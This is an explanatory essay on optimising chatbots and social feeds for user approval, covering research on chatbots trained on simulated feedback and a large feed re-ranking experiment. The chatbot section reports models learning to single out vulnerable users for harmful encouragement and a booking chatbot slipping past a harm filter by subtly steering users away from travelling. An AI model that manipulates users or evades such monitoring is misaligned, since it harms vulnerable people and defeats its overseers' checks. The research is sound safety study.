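Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of ordinary users but only 20% of vulnerable ones approve of honest advice, while 30% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones approve of encouragement. A system would then get the most approval by targeting vulnerable users with encouragement and giving ordinary users honest advice.

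| Behaviour | Average approval when 2% of users are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 78.8% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 31.2% |
| Honest with ordinary users, encouraging with vulnerable ones | 80.2% |

A chatbot that treated all users alike would get the highest average approval by being honest. Harming vulnerable users raises that average only if the chatbot can identify them, which is the kind of prediction a personalised feed also makes. The harm is also easy to miss, because someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

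Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong with the trained models. The researchers also used another language model to try to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but the booking chatbot learned a way around the filter. It stopped lying about failed bookings, which users would soon have discovered, and instead steered people away from travelling in ways they might never notice. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

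The main weakness of these experiments is that they used only simulated users, who may be easier to manipulate than real people and whom the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour in particular ways. The experiments also do not support the argument about long horizons. When Williams and colleagues extended planning from one or two steps to as many as ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They suspect that their method was too weak to exploit the longer horizon.

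### Do people gain from re-ranked feeds?

Exploits that get past ratings may be rarer or milder than clickbait. Of the four invented videos, only the false health video gets high ratings it doesn't deserve. To get a high rating, a video has to give viewers something they like, and a great deal of junk doesn't.

Recent studies also suggest that people can describe feeds they would prefer. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants interviewed about what they wanted to see generally preferred the resulting feed to a baseline, although a notable number preferred the baseline. The method of asking mattered, since people who filled in a structured form showed no clear preference. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young American adults design news feeds for imaginary people, and concluded that ranking by stated preferences could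 usefully complement engagement ranking.

The experiment by Stray and colleagues is the strongest test because it was large and long. They used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants saw either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted posts with insults or moral outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about each party.

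The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The experience measure combines four survey questions about people's recent time on social media, and a negative number means a worse experience.

| Ranking | Hostility between parties | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| All five alternatives together | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| Promote compassion and reasoning, demote insults and outrage | −0.042 | No significant change |
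| Add news | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Challenge stereotypes | No significant change | −0.064 |

On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees out of 100, which would undo about two and a half years of the long-run increase in the United States. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. Piccardi and colleagues had found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. At least on X, then, a less hostile feed need not reduce engagement.

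A platform that chose rankings by satisfaction would have rejected the added news, which reduced hostility the most but gave people the worst experience. Demoting insults and outrage was the better option because it reduced hostility almost as much without significantly worsening reported experience. None of the changes was large, and across all five rankings Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

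The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because creators would then make more constructive posts. They may be right, but creators could also learn to write posts that a classifier rates as compassionate even though they aren't. The experiment, like a holdout, couldn't detect how creators would adapt.
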